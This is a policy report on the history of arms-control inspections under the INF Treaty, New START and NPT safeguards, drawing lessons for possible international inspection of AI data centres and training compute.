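A team of up to ten inspectors flew to an agreed point of entry and, within four hours of landing, named the site it wanted to inspect. The host then had to take the team there, usually within about a day, and the team could stay for up to a day. Inspectors could enter any building, shed or vehicle in the agreed area that was big enough to hold a banned item.

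During the first visits, Soviet officers resisted taking the SS-20 out of its sealed canister, saying it became so unstable outside that they never removed it. They eventually relented, and the Americans measured and weighed both stages with their own instruments.

Destroying the missiles took three years. The US Army bolted Pershing motors to a stand, burned off the fuel and crushed the casings, while the Air Force sawed its cruise missiles in half. The Soviets blew up or launched many of theirs. By May 1991 inspectors had watched the destruction of 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones.

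Each side could make 20 short-notice visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. In the treaty's first six years, each side made all 105 visits its quota allowed, even though the Soviet Union collapsed during that time.

The United States did part of its verification by satellite. When the Americans asked, Soviet crews rolled their SS-25 missiles out of the garages and opened the garage roofs for 12 hours, so that satellites could confirm there were no SS-20s among them. They did this six times in the first year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Upbeat After 1st Year* (1989).

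Hosts protected their secrets with simple methods. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* describes butcher paper over the dials in Soviet launch centres and tarpaulins over American computer consoles. Escorts accompanied inspectors everywhere except their living quarters, and hosts could search the inspectors' equipment. American officials still worried that a Soviet inspector in Utah might build an eavesdropping device with parts from the local Radio Shack. Neither side caught an inspector doing anything illegal in the first year, though some spying may have gone undetected.

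### At the gates of Votkinsk and Magna

The fifth kind of inspection, portal monitoring, stationed inspectors at a plant's gates. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (1993), the inspection agency's own history, sets out the rules. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant around the clock for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant. Both sides would lose the right to station inspectors if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviets went 12 months in a row without assembling lookalike missiles.

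The inspectors at Votkinsk had to make sure no SS-20 left the plant disguised as an SS-25. The two missiles' canisters and railcars looked alike. The most useful difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. Inspectors measured every railcar big enough to hold a missile, and eight times a year they could choose a missile and have its canister opened.

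Opening eight canisters a year was a deterrent, but inspectors could easily miss cheating. Suppose 80 missiles left the plant in a year and four of them were SS-20s in disguise. Inspectors who opened eight canisters at random would have a 35% chance of finding at least one of the four. This helps explain why the Americans also wanted an X-ray machine that could check every missile.

The United States had no comparable problem, because it assembled no missile that resembled a banned one. But the Soviets insisted on what Bohlen and colleagues call "optical equality", and the two sides settled on Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until June 1987. Soviet inspectors there watched 400 to 500 vehicles come and go each week and measured the larger loads with a striped pole. They used four television cameras, while the Americans at Votkinsk used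 28. The Soviets probably learned little at Magna about whether the United States was cheating, but the arrangement meant that both countries had foreign inspectors outside a weapons plant.

Hercules had to admit the inspectors without exposing its work on other kinds of rocket motors, which it still made at the same large complex. It worked with the inspection agency to put a double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, around the 185 acres where it had made the Pershing motors. Any vehicle large enough to carry the biggest Pershing stage had to leave by a single new road past the Soviet post. Smaller vehicles used two other exits, which the Soviets also watched. All employees and senior managers received training in the treaty and in security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chapter on the preparations. Lajoie praised the company's cooperation after a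 difficult start.

Private firms also supplied inspectors. Hughes Technical Services won a contract to run the American equipment at Votkinsk and provided up to 23 of the 30 people there, including engineers, linguists and chefs. They lived on about two and a half acres and could leave only with an escort. They had to ask permission a day in advance, and the Soviets often refused.

### The X-ray dispute

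The Americans wanted to use an X-ray machine called CargoScan, which engineers had to develop after the treaty was signed, at a cost of somewhere between $6 million and $14 million. It X-rayed a slice of each missile through the railcar and canister to measure the second stage. It was so powerful that it might also reveal details of the rocket motor, even the composition of its fuel. The Soviets asked for extensive test results and technical documents, and American officials privately called the requests reasonable.

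The two governments signed a detailed agreement on the use of the X-ray scanner in December 1989. By February 1990 the Soviets were raising new concerns about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of data on magnetic tape. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviets refused because they had not yet agreed that the machine was ready. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building in the American compound, where inspectors could watch it while the two governments talked.

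On 9 March the Soviets took the railcar away and sent out two more without letting the Americans scan them. The American commander declared that they had violated his government's treaty rights and asked them to open the first missile's canister, which they did. Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart. According to the Federation of American Scientists' chapter, experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and changed the procedures in ways that met the Soviet concerns without making the machine less useful. The machine was working by the end of the month.

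The dispute over the X-ray was the most serious quarrel about portal monitoring in the treaty's first three years. It stayed small partly because the American inspectors could look inside the first canister while the diplomats argued. The Americans protested the refusal but didn't treat it as proof of cheating, whereas Washington later did treat Iraq's refusals that way.

### What inspectors could miss

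In May 1988 the Senate approved the treaty by 93 to 5. The debate had mostly been about missiles the Soviets might be hiding from inspectors. The Soviets had declared about 650 SS-20s. The CIA's estimate was close to that number, but analysts at the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought there were far more. Senator Jesse Helms, the treaty's leading critic, accused Moscow of hiding between 165 and 300 missiles. Inspectors eventually watched the destruction of 654, which matched the Soviet declaration but couldn't prove that there were no others.

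According to the CIA file, the administration answered that a few hidden missiles would not matter. Nitze argued that the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing. Without testing and practice, he said, the missiles would soon lose their military value. Under this standard, inspection only had to catch cheating that was large enough to be dangerous, and catch it early enough for a response. Weinberger told the Senate that nobody had claimed the verification was perfect.

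Inspections under the treaty ended on schedule in 2001. According to American intelligence, Russia began secretly developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how Russia allegedly disguised its tests. It first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then flew it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

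The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014. Russia denied it and later said the missile could fly less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019, Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, but American officials objected that a static display couldn't show how far the missile could fly. The United States suspended its participation in February, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

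Continuing the inspections might not have helped much, because the short-notice teams could visit only sites on the original lists and the resident Americans watched one plant. Russia could have built and tested a new missile somewhere else. Washington found the suspected violation through its own intelligence, and the treaty gave it no right to send inspectors to any site it suspected.

### Lessons for AI inspections

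The INF Treaty is good evidence that two hostile nuclear powers can tolerate each other's inspectors outside their weapons plants for years. American inspectors stayed at the Votkinsk plant until 2009 because a later treaty, START I, allowed them to remain after the INF inspections ended. The method suited missiles because they are large and inspectors can count them as they leave a factory.

Inspectors at the gates of a data centre could count chips in much the same way, but they wouldn't learn what the chips were computing. Someone could also send a trained model out of the building over a cable. To monitor that, inspectors would need equipment on the network, which would carry all the risks of a tap that copies everything.

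Portal monitoring might work better at chip factories, but the most important ones are in Taiwan. The INF Treaty overcame a similar difficulty. Five NATO countries and two Soviet allies had the missiles on their territory, and each exchanged diplomatic notes with the opposing superpower to authorise inspections. Beijing, which claims Taiwan as part of China, would be very reluctant to exchange such notes with Taipei.

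The INF Treaty was easier to inspect because it abolished the missiles it covered. A country reveals little by showing a rival a missile it is about to destroy, and after the deadline a single surviving missile would have been a violation. In 1989 American officials already expected the planned limits on long-range missiles to be harder to check, because inspectors would have to count weapons that both sides were keeping. An AI treaty would almost certainly leave most data centres running, so the Votkinsk factory, which went on making legal missiles, is a better comparison than the bases that closed. Votkinsk also needed the most inspection equipment and caused the worst dispute.

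Even at Votkinsk, inspectors could tell a permitted missile from a banned one by measuring a difference of 20 centimetres. Nobody has found such a simple physical difference between a permitted training run and a forbidden one. CargoScan started work about 22 months after the treaty took effect, although both sides had agreed on what it should measure. AI developers can produce several generations of models in that time.

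Nitze's argument for tolerating a few hidden missiles is also weaker for AI. A developer can test a secret model indoors, on the machines that run it, without a launch site or trained troops. A model kept in storage would become outdated, but its owner could still copy and deploy it quickly. The 9M729 dispute may be a closer parallel, because it was about what a missile could do, which nobody could determine just by looking at it.

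Under an AI treaty, the United States would also mainly host inspectors rather than send them. Under the INF Treaty, it had made 459 short-term visits and hosted 275 by June 1994, and Americans still found it uncomfortable to have Soviet inspectors around. One official predicted in 1989 that the next treaty would draw more attention to the disadvantages of admitting inspectors, including the cost of protecting American secrets.

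Gorbachev was an unusual Soviet leader, and Bohlen and colleagues doubt that his predecessors would have reached the same agreement. China may not produce a leader like him. But in 1987 it was the United States that refused unlimited inspection. An offer of intrusive AI inspections from either government should therefore carry little weight until that government agrees to the same inspections at its own sites.

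## New START and China's refusal to join a successor

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from February 2011 to February 2026. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had dealt mostly with missiles that the host was about to destroy. Under New START, inspectors visited bases where armed missiles stood ready to launch and counted the warheads without seeing them. China never joined the treaty and has refused to join a successor.

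### Counting warheads under covers

Many long-range missiles carry several warheads, each in its own re-entry vehicle, a casing that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere. Satellites can count silos, but they can't see how many re-entry vehicles are under a missile's nose cone. START I, the 1991 treaty, therefore assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, which led to large overcounts. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, the last data exchange under START I showed more than 5,900 deployed American warheads, while the Pentagon put the number below 2,200. Under New START, each side declared the actual number on each missile, and the other side could pick a missile and check its count.

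The treaty called this check a Type One inspection. The steps below come mainly from its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* and the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

1. The inspecting side gave as little as 32 hours' notice that a team was coming.
2. As under the INF Treaty, the team named the base within four hours of landing, and the host had about a day to take it there. The host also had to restrict the movement of missiles at the base.
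3. The host supplied a list of how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile. They read its unique identifier, a permanent mark that worked like a serial number, from a spot their escort selected.
4. The host could put covers over the re-entry vehicles to protect sensitive details, as long as the number of them remained evident.
5. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the list.

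Each year, each side could make ten Type One visits and eight Type Two visits, which were for places that held only weapons not ready for use. That total of 18 was lower than the 28 short-notice visits START I had allowed, but the Union of Concerned Scientists points out that one Type One visit accomplished as much as two of the older inspections.

Inspecting only ten missiles a year still made cheating risky. Suppose a country with 400 deployed missiles secretly added one warhead to each of 40. Inspectors who chose ten missiles at random would have about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the 40. The real chance was somewhat lower because some Type One visits were to bomber bases. The country would be taking that risk for 40 extra warheads, less than 3% of its warhead limit.

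Both sides had also agreed to gaps in the count. Each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found none on board. The treaty didn't track warheads once crews had taken them off their missiles.

Inspectors could count covered AI chips in the same way, but they would learn less from the count. A re-entry vehicle can hold only one warhead, while one AI chip may be several times as powerful as another.

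Between visits, the two sides exchanged full lists of their forces twice a year and notified each other whenever something important moved, such as a heavy bomber leaving its home country for more than 24 hours. They sent 1,800 notifications in the first year. American inspectors no longer watched the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk, so Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left, and American satellites could follow it. Each side also shared telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits in flight, from up to five tests a year. START I had required much more, but New START didn't restrict new types of missile, so neither side needed as much test data.

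The negotiators kept some sites closed to inspectors by banning an activity there. The United States stores missile-defence interceptors in silos, and Russia would have had the right to inspect any silo that might hold a long-range missile instead. So the treaty prohibited both sides from converting interceptor silos to hold long-range missiles, or missile silos to hold interceptors. Inspectors then had no grounds for opening an interceptor silo, because it could not legally hold a long-range missile. The United States had already converted five missile silos in California to hold interceptors, and it only had to show those to Russia once.

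An AI treaty could use this approach by forbidding frontier training at certain military data centres and then leaving them closed to inspectors. The safeguard would be weaker, because converting a silo takes construction work that satellites would probably notice, while a data centre can be switched to forbidden work without any construction.

The first American team arrived in Russia on 13 April 2011, according to the State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). Each country used all 18 of its visits in the first year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, told the magazine that when Russia declared an inspection, the United States would declare its own about a day later. If both countries had used their full quota in each of the nine treaty years before the pandemic,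 they would have made 324 visits. The State Department's final total was 328, and the last few presumably took place in early 2020.

### How the inspections stopped

In 2020 the United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections because of COVID-19, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington group. They extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, but inspections didn't resume. The United States tried to restart them in 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, but Russia refused on 8 August. NTI's *New START Treaty* records that the Russian foreign ministry blamed American travel restrictions, which Moscow said gave the United States an unfair advantage because American inspectors could still reach Russia while Russian inspectors couldn't reach the United States.

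The complaint was about a real problem, because a country can't use its inspection rights if its inspectors can't get visas or flights. But Russia did not try very hard to solve it. The treaty had a commission for settling such disputes, and Russia postponed the commission's meeting that November, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. President Vladimir Putin's reasons for suspending Russia's participation in February 2023 went well beyond inspectors' travel. He cited American support for Ukraine, which Russia wanted to end before it would return to the treaty.

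Russia promised to stay within the limits but stopped sending data and notifications. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* describes how the United States then withheld its own data, notifications and telemetry and barred Russian inspectors. The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) states that the United States could not certify Russia's compliance. American officials thought Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026) notes that this estimate came from remote monitoring. With inspections and declarations, the Americans would at least have had Russia's declared warhead count for each missile and a way to check it.

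This kind of uncertainty can encourage an arms race. In *Nukes Without Limits?*, Dumbacher (2026) interviewed Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations. Elliott expected that without inspections, the ranges in intelligence estimates would widen and military commanders would ask for more weapons as a result.

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The same day, Trump called for a new and better treaty. A week later Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

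Nobody has negotiated a replacement. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, quoted a source as saying that the United States and Russia had no dialogue on one and that Moscow saw no point in making more proposals. On 19 November Trump, Putin and China's President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and announced no talks on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010, but it has produced no tangible arms control, as Daryl Kimball observes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

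The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's nuclear sites any time soon. It suggests agreements that states could check with national and commercial satellites.

### Why China won't join

China's official argument is that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. It has an estimated 620 warheads, while they have more than 5,000 each, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear* (2026). In *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, Shen (2026) told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that asking China to join three-way talks was not "fair, reasonable or realistic". The ambassador said the countries with the largest arsenals should first make drastic, verifiable and legally binding cuts, which would create the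 conditions for others to take part. Shen gave no number at which China would join.

The smaller size of China's arsenal can't fully explain its refusal. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads is more than twice China's entire stockpile, so China could have accepted the same limit without giving up any weapons. It would have lost its secrecy immediately, along with some freedom to expand its arsenal later.

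New START's inspection annex required each side to supply diagrams of its missile bases, with the location of every silo. For mobile missiles, the diagrams had to include the buildings in each basing area and the major roads connecting them, even though a mobile missile survives an attack mainly because the attacker doesn't know where it is.

The same information from inspections is more dangerous to a small nuclear force than to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker could find and destroy 90% of a country's warheads. A country with 620 would have 62 left and a country with 5,000 would have 500. If inspections helped the attacker to reach 98%, the first country would have 12 left and the second 100. A government might doubt that 12 warheads would get through missile defences, and therefore that it could still deter an attack. In May 2026 China and Russia jointly condemned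 Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile shield, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* (2026).

China's stated policy on transparency fits this reasoning. China's State Council Information Office argues in its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and that openness about intentions and policies matters most. Its main example is China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which no inspector can check. China accepts some openness when it chooses the terms, as when it told several countries in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific in 2024. Rust (2025) writes in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* that detailed transparency about the arsenal was never likely.

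China also links arms control to other disputes. It suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. The same disputes could disrupt an AI inspection agreement between the two countries, which already disagree over chips.

### The American reply

The day after New START expired, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, gave the American case in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026). He acknowledged that on-site inspections had been useful, but argued that the treaty had held the United States back while China built up its forces in secret. He said China was on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and that a treaty with Russia alone had become "simply inappropriate". Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said the same thing two days earlier, according to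 *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (Kimball, 2026).

Both governments' arguments have some merit. China's stockpile is still about an eighth the size of the American or Russian one, but the Pentagon estimates that it has nearly tripled since 2020. Dumbacher reports that China could match American nuclear forces by 2035, at which point its argument about size would no longer hold. The world total has fallen from 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000, mostly through American and Soviet or Russian cuts, but those cuts didn't bring China into the talks.

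The United States plans to change China's mind by building more weapons. *Arms control head says continued weapons modernization will grab China's "attention"* (Salem, 2026) reports that DiNanno told senators new weapons, including 150 B-21 bombers, would push China to negotiate. Jane Vaynman, co-author of the theory about the trade-off between transparency and security, told Dumbacher she couldn't see why Russia and China wouldn't increase their own numbers in response. The Federation of American Scientists adds that it isn't clear what Washington would give up in return for Chinese concessions, and suggests parts of Golden Dome as one possibility.

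Without inspections, the two countries can't settle even narrow factual disputes. DiNanno accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, the method of muffling explosions that had worried negotiators in the test-ban talks. Shen denied it. The Arms Control Association reports that the international monitoring network detected two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tonnes of explosive power at which the network can identify a test, so the organisation that runs it could not determine the cause. An on-site inspection might have helped, but no state can request one until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty enters into force.

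### Which side is behind in AI?

China could make much the same argument about AI hardware. According to Epoch AI, the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, close to the eightfold gap in warheads. The gap between the two countries' best models is narrower, with Chinese developers months behind rather than years.

If a treaty limited total compute, China could reasonably demand that the United States cut first. A freeze would keep China in second place, while an equal limit at China's level would require the United States to shut down most of its chips. Getting both governments to accept either option looks difficult.

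The argument that China is too small to matter is much weaker against a limit on single training runs. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. If they could work together at 40% efficiency, they would reach 10^26 operations in about a day and a half. China's nuclear arsenal is well below the New START limit, but its AI training could pass a common threshold for inspection many times a year.

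China's reasons for secrecy are also different for AI. Its missiles need to be hard to find, but its large data centres are already visible from space. China would still have a reason to keep inspectors out, since learning which chips it lacks could help the United States tighten its export controls.

The country that leads in AI has at least as much reason to worry about inspections. Russian officers could count covered warheads in North Dakota without learning how to build better ones, but an AI inspector could learn a good deal from a developer's training code. Both countries could therefore end up defending secrecy, the United States because it is ahead and China because it is behind.

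A government that is behind often wants limits on whatever its rival has more of, although Khrushchev seems to have resisted inspections partly to hide Soviet weakness. Russia has thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, more than the United States has, and successive American governments have tried to bring those weapons into a treaty. DiNanno called their absence the most glaring shortfall of the New START model. China's demand that the largest arsenals shrink first follows the same logic. If Chinese AI models overtook American ones, American officials would probably become keener on limiting AI models, and Chinese officials less keen.

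Which country is ahead could also change faster in AI than in nuclear weapons. China took about five years to nearly triple its stockpile, while a lead of a few months in AI could disappear before negotiators agree on what inspectors may see. A government that doesn't know whether it will be ahead when a treaty takes effect has some reason to choose rules it could accept in either position. It may also put off the talks until it is ahead.

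## The NPT exemption for nuclear-weapon states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them, and the treaty doesn't require them to admit inspectors. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must open their entire peaceful nuclear industry to inspection.

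The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, and their system of checks is called safeguards. According to the IAEA's *More on Safeguards agreements*, a state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The state declares this material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect any movement of material between visits. They are looking for diversion, which means taking material from a power station or fuel plant to make a bomb.

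### Why West Germany and Japan objected

In March 1967 Adrian Fisher, the acting head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote to the secretary of state about the draft article on inspection. His *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* reports that West Germany feared the article could become a basis for communist espionage or for interference in industry, and particularly wanted to keep out Soviet inspectors. An American official just back from talks in Bonn thought this was solvable, because the IAEA's rules already allowed a state to reject individual inspectors. Washington could confirm that in writing and promise to back West Germany if anyone challenged a refusal.

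The commercial complaint was harder to answer. Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons expected inspections to disrupt their plants and expose trade secrets, while their American and British competitors would have neither problem. Negotiators tried and failed to write an article on inspections in the nuclear-weapon states, according to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history with the text of the later agreement. By late 1967 the dispute was a serious obstacle to the treaty.

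The United States could address the commercial complaint by letting the IAEA inspect American power stations and fuel plants. Inspections there would not remove the underlying inequality, because five states would still have uninspected weapons and the rest would have none.

### Johnson's offer of December 1967

On 2 December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would not accept itself. He offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

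The offer surprised diplomats, but American officials had been considering it for at least nine months. Fisher's file includes a draft memorandum to the president proposing such an offer "at a propitious time", to calm allies who feared industrial espionage. Officials were already sounding out leaders in Congress.

*Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, said the United States was offering to open more than 80 reactors to inspection. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that only six, all in military establishments, would stay closed. The exclusion covered the entire American weapons programme, even though it applied to few reactors. The Soviet Union made no such offer and continued to refuse foreign inspectors.

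The State Department history calls the American and British offers instrumental in winning over the main industrial countries, and West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the offers' importance. But the history is the American government's account of its own success, and the offers were not the only inducement. According to the 1967 memorandum, the West Germans also wanted a guaranteed supply of nuclear fuel and a veto over the use of American nuclear weapons on their soil, and Washington was prepared to discuss both. West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, years before the agreement that would put Johnson's promise into practice took effect.

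### Hundreds of plants listed, a few inspected

The IAEA could not afford to inspect every facility that the United States and Britain had offered. In 1970 nearly 50 governments began working out the terms of inspection under the treaty. They realised that the two countries had as many eligible facilities as all the countries without nuclear weapons combined, so inspecting every American and British one would double the safeguards budget.

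Australia led a group that proposed full inspections only at American and British plants of advanced design or sensitive in international competition. West Germany, Japan and Italy endorsed the idea. Their support suggests they cared more about sharing the commercial burden than about checking what the United States did with its uranium.

The agreement that followed is called a voluntary-offer agreement, because the NPT does not require it. The United States signed it in 1977, the Senate approved it unanimously in July 1980, and it took effect that December. It works in four steps:

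1. The US government gives the IAEA a list of facilities that have no direct national-security significance. It alone decides which ones qualify.
2. The IAEA chooses facilities from the list. It must avoid putting one American company at a disadvantage to its competitors.
3. At the chosen plants, inspectors follow the same procedures as in countries without nuclear weapons. The IAEA can also put plants in a second, lighter category, which mainly have to supply design information and accounts.
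4. The United States can take a facility off the list if it becomes associated with national-security work. It can also move nuclear material out of a listed plant to anywhere it likes, including a plant that is closed to inspectors.

If Japan moved safeguarded plutonium into a weapons programme, it would violate the NPT. The United States could do the same with its own safeguarded plutonium by following the withdrawal procedures in its safeguards agreement. Inspectors can therefore verify that the American material is where the government says it is, but they cannot require that it stay in peaceful use.

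The United States listed more than 200 facilities in 1980, and in early 1981 the IAEA selected three of them, two power reactors and a fuel plant. It then chose new ones about every two years until 1988. From 1990 to 1993 it selected none because it was short of money, according to DTIRP's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, a summary by a Pentagon programme that prepares sites for treaty inspections. By 1998 the list had grown to 250 facilities. A few years later inspectors were visiting four sites every month, and most of what they checked was weapons-grade material the United States no longer needed for defence. President Clinton had offered to put such material under safeguards in 1993, and the United States paid for the inspections.

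The list had about 265 entries in July 2008, according to *International Safeguards* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear sites in the United States. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* reports that more than 250 NRC-licensed facilities were on the list at some time between 1980 and December 2020, and that the IAEA inspected 12 of them, or less than 5%. In 2022, only one American facility, a storage site, was under safeguards, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website that draws on the IAEA's annual reports.

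These numbers are low less because of American reluctance than because safeguards are expensive and an extra inspection in a country with nuclear weapons usually achieves little or nothing, as Hibbs (2013) explains in *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy*. Even if inspectors confirm that one reactor in Illinois is peaceful, the United States still has thousands of warheads. While Mohamed ElBaradei ran the IAEA, from 1997 to 2009, its policy was to add safeguards in these countries only for a specific benefit or if a member state paid. In 1996 the US government's Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering all the nuclear material in the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 days of inspection a year at about 875 locations, compared with the 8,200 days inspectors were then spending worldwide.

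When the IAEA did choose a sensitive plant, the United States let inspectors in. From August 1983 to July 1985, they could make a limited number of unannounced visits to the centrifuge halls of an enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. Centrifuge designs are commercial and military secrets, so these visits are some evidence that Washington will sometimes admit inspectors to advanced technology sites. But the inspectors came from an international agency, and the government itself had put the plant on the list.

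### China's narrower offer

China was the last of the five to offer any civilian facilities for inspection. In 1985 its delegate Zhou Ping told the IAEA's annual conference that China would place "some of its civilian nuclear installations" under safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. Inspectors had recently made their first visit to such facilities in the Soviet Union. China's agreement took effect in September 1989, more than two years before it joined the NPT.

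The IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989) covers only the peaceful facilities that China designates, whereas the American offer covers all US nuclear facilities except the sensitive ones. China can add or remove facilities as it sees fit, and can withdraw nuclear material by notifying the IAEA. After consultation, it can end the agreement with six months' notice. The IAEA needs China's consent to each inspector. If repeated refusals hold up inspections, the agency's board takes up the matter.

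By April 2026 China had submitted 30 facilities for IAEA safeguards, including several kinds of reactor, an enrichment plant and a fuel production line, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The IAEA applies safeguards at very few of them. In 2019 China had three facilities under safeguards, compared with 34 in Argentina, 33 in Canada and 22 in Belgium, according to *The Annual Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020). By 2022 China had two, a power reactor and an enrichment plant.

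The enrichment plant is inspected more because of Russia than because of the NPT. Hibbs explains that Russia supplied China with two such plants, and the supply agreement required safeguards at one of them. China accepted foreign inspectors at a sensitive site to get technology it wanted.

### The Additional Protocols

After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had been building undeclared nuclear facilities, which inspectors had missed because they visited only declared sites. The agency's members responded with the 1997 Model Additional Protocol, a standard text for extending each state's safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, as summarised in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), states must report on everything from uranium mines to waste sites. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice,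 or as little as two hours when they are already there for another inspection. They can also take environmental samples at places the state has not declared, since traces of uranium or plutonium can reveal secret work.

Members raised the old grievance again as soon as they began negotiating the new rules. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a Brookhaven history, reconstruct the talks from the official records. In October 1996 the nuclear-weapon states argued for a title that would have limited the protocol to countries already under full safeguards, excluding themselves and a few states outside the NPT. Most other governments refused. Germany and Japan insisted on "a certain degree of parallelism" between what the nuclear-weapon states accepted and what other countries did. Rosenthal and colleagues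 conclude that the board could not have reached consensus without commitments from all five nuclear-weapon states.

In January 1997 Britain presented a text, agreed by the five, that left each of them to choose the measures it would accept. The Americans warned that it was the most all five would agree to. Australia wanted them to consult the IAEA before choosing, but China and Russia objected, and the final text left that requirement out. At the board's meeting in May, each of the five announced what it would do:

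- The United States would accept the entire protocol except for information or locations of direct national-security significance.
- Britain and France would apply it to activities that involved states without nuclear weapons, and would allow inspectors to visit.
- Russia and China made similar offers to the British and French ones, but without the visits.

The United States signed its Additional Protocol with the IAEA in 1998. The Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law in 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009. Its national-security exclusion lets the government withhold information or refuse access altogether, and the United States alone decides when it applies. The United States can also choose managed access, in which the host covers or withholds sensitive items but must make a reasonable effort to supply the necessary data some other way. Other countries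 can also use managed access, but they do not have the exclusion. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the American protocol exists mainly to help the IAEA develop techniques for use in countries without nuclear weapons.

China's protocol took effect in March 2002, and its foreign ministry points out that China was the first of the five nuclear-weapon states to bring one into force. The protocol requires China to report on nuclear trade and cooperation with states that have no nuclear weapons, but it gives inspectors no physical access. China finished almost seven years before the United States partly because it had promised much less, so early ratification is weak evidence of how much inspection a country will allow.

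| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope of the voluntary offer** | All nuclear facilities except those with direct national-security significance | Peaceful facilities that China designates |
| **Facilities listed** | About 265 (2008) | 30 (2026) |
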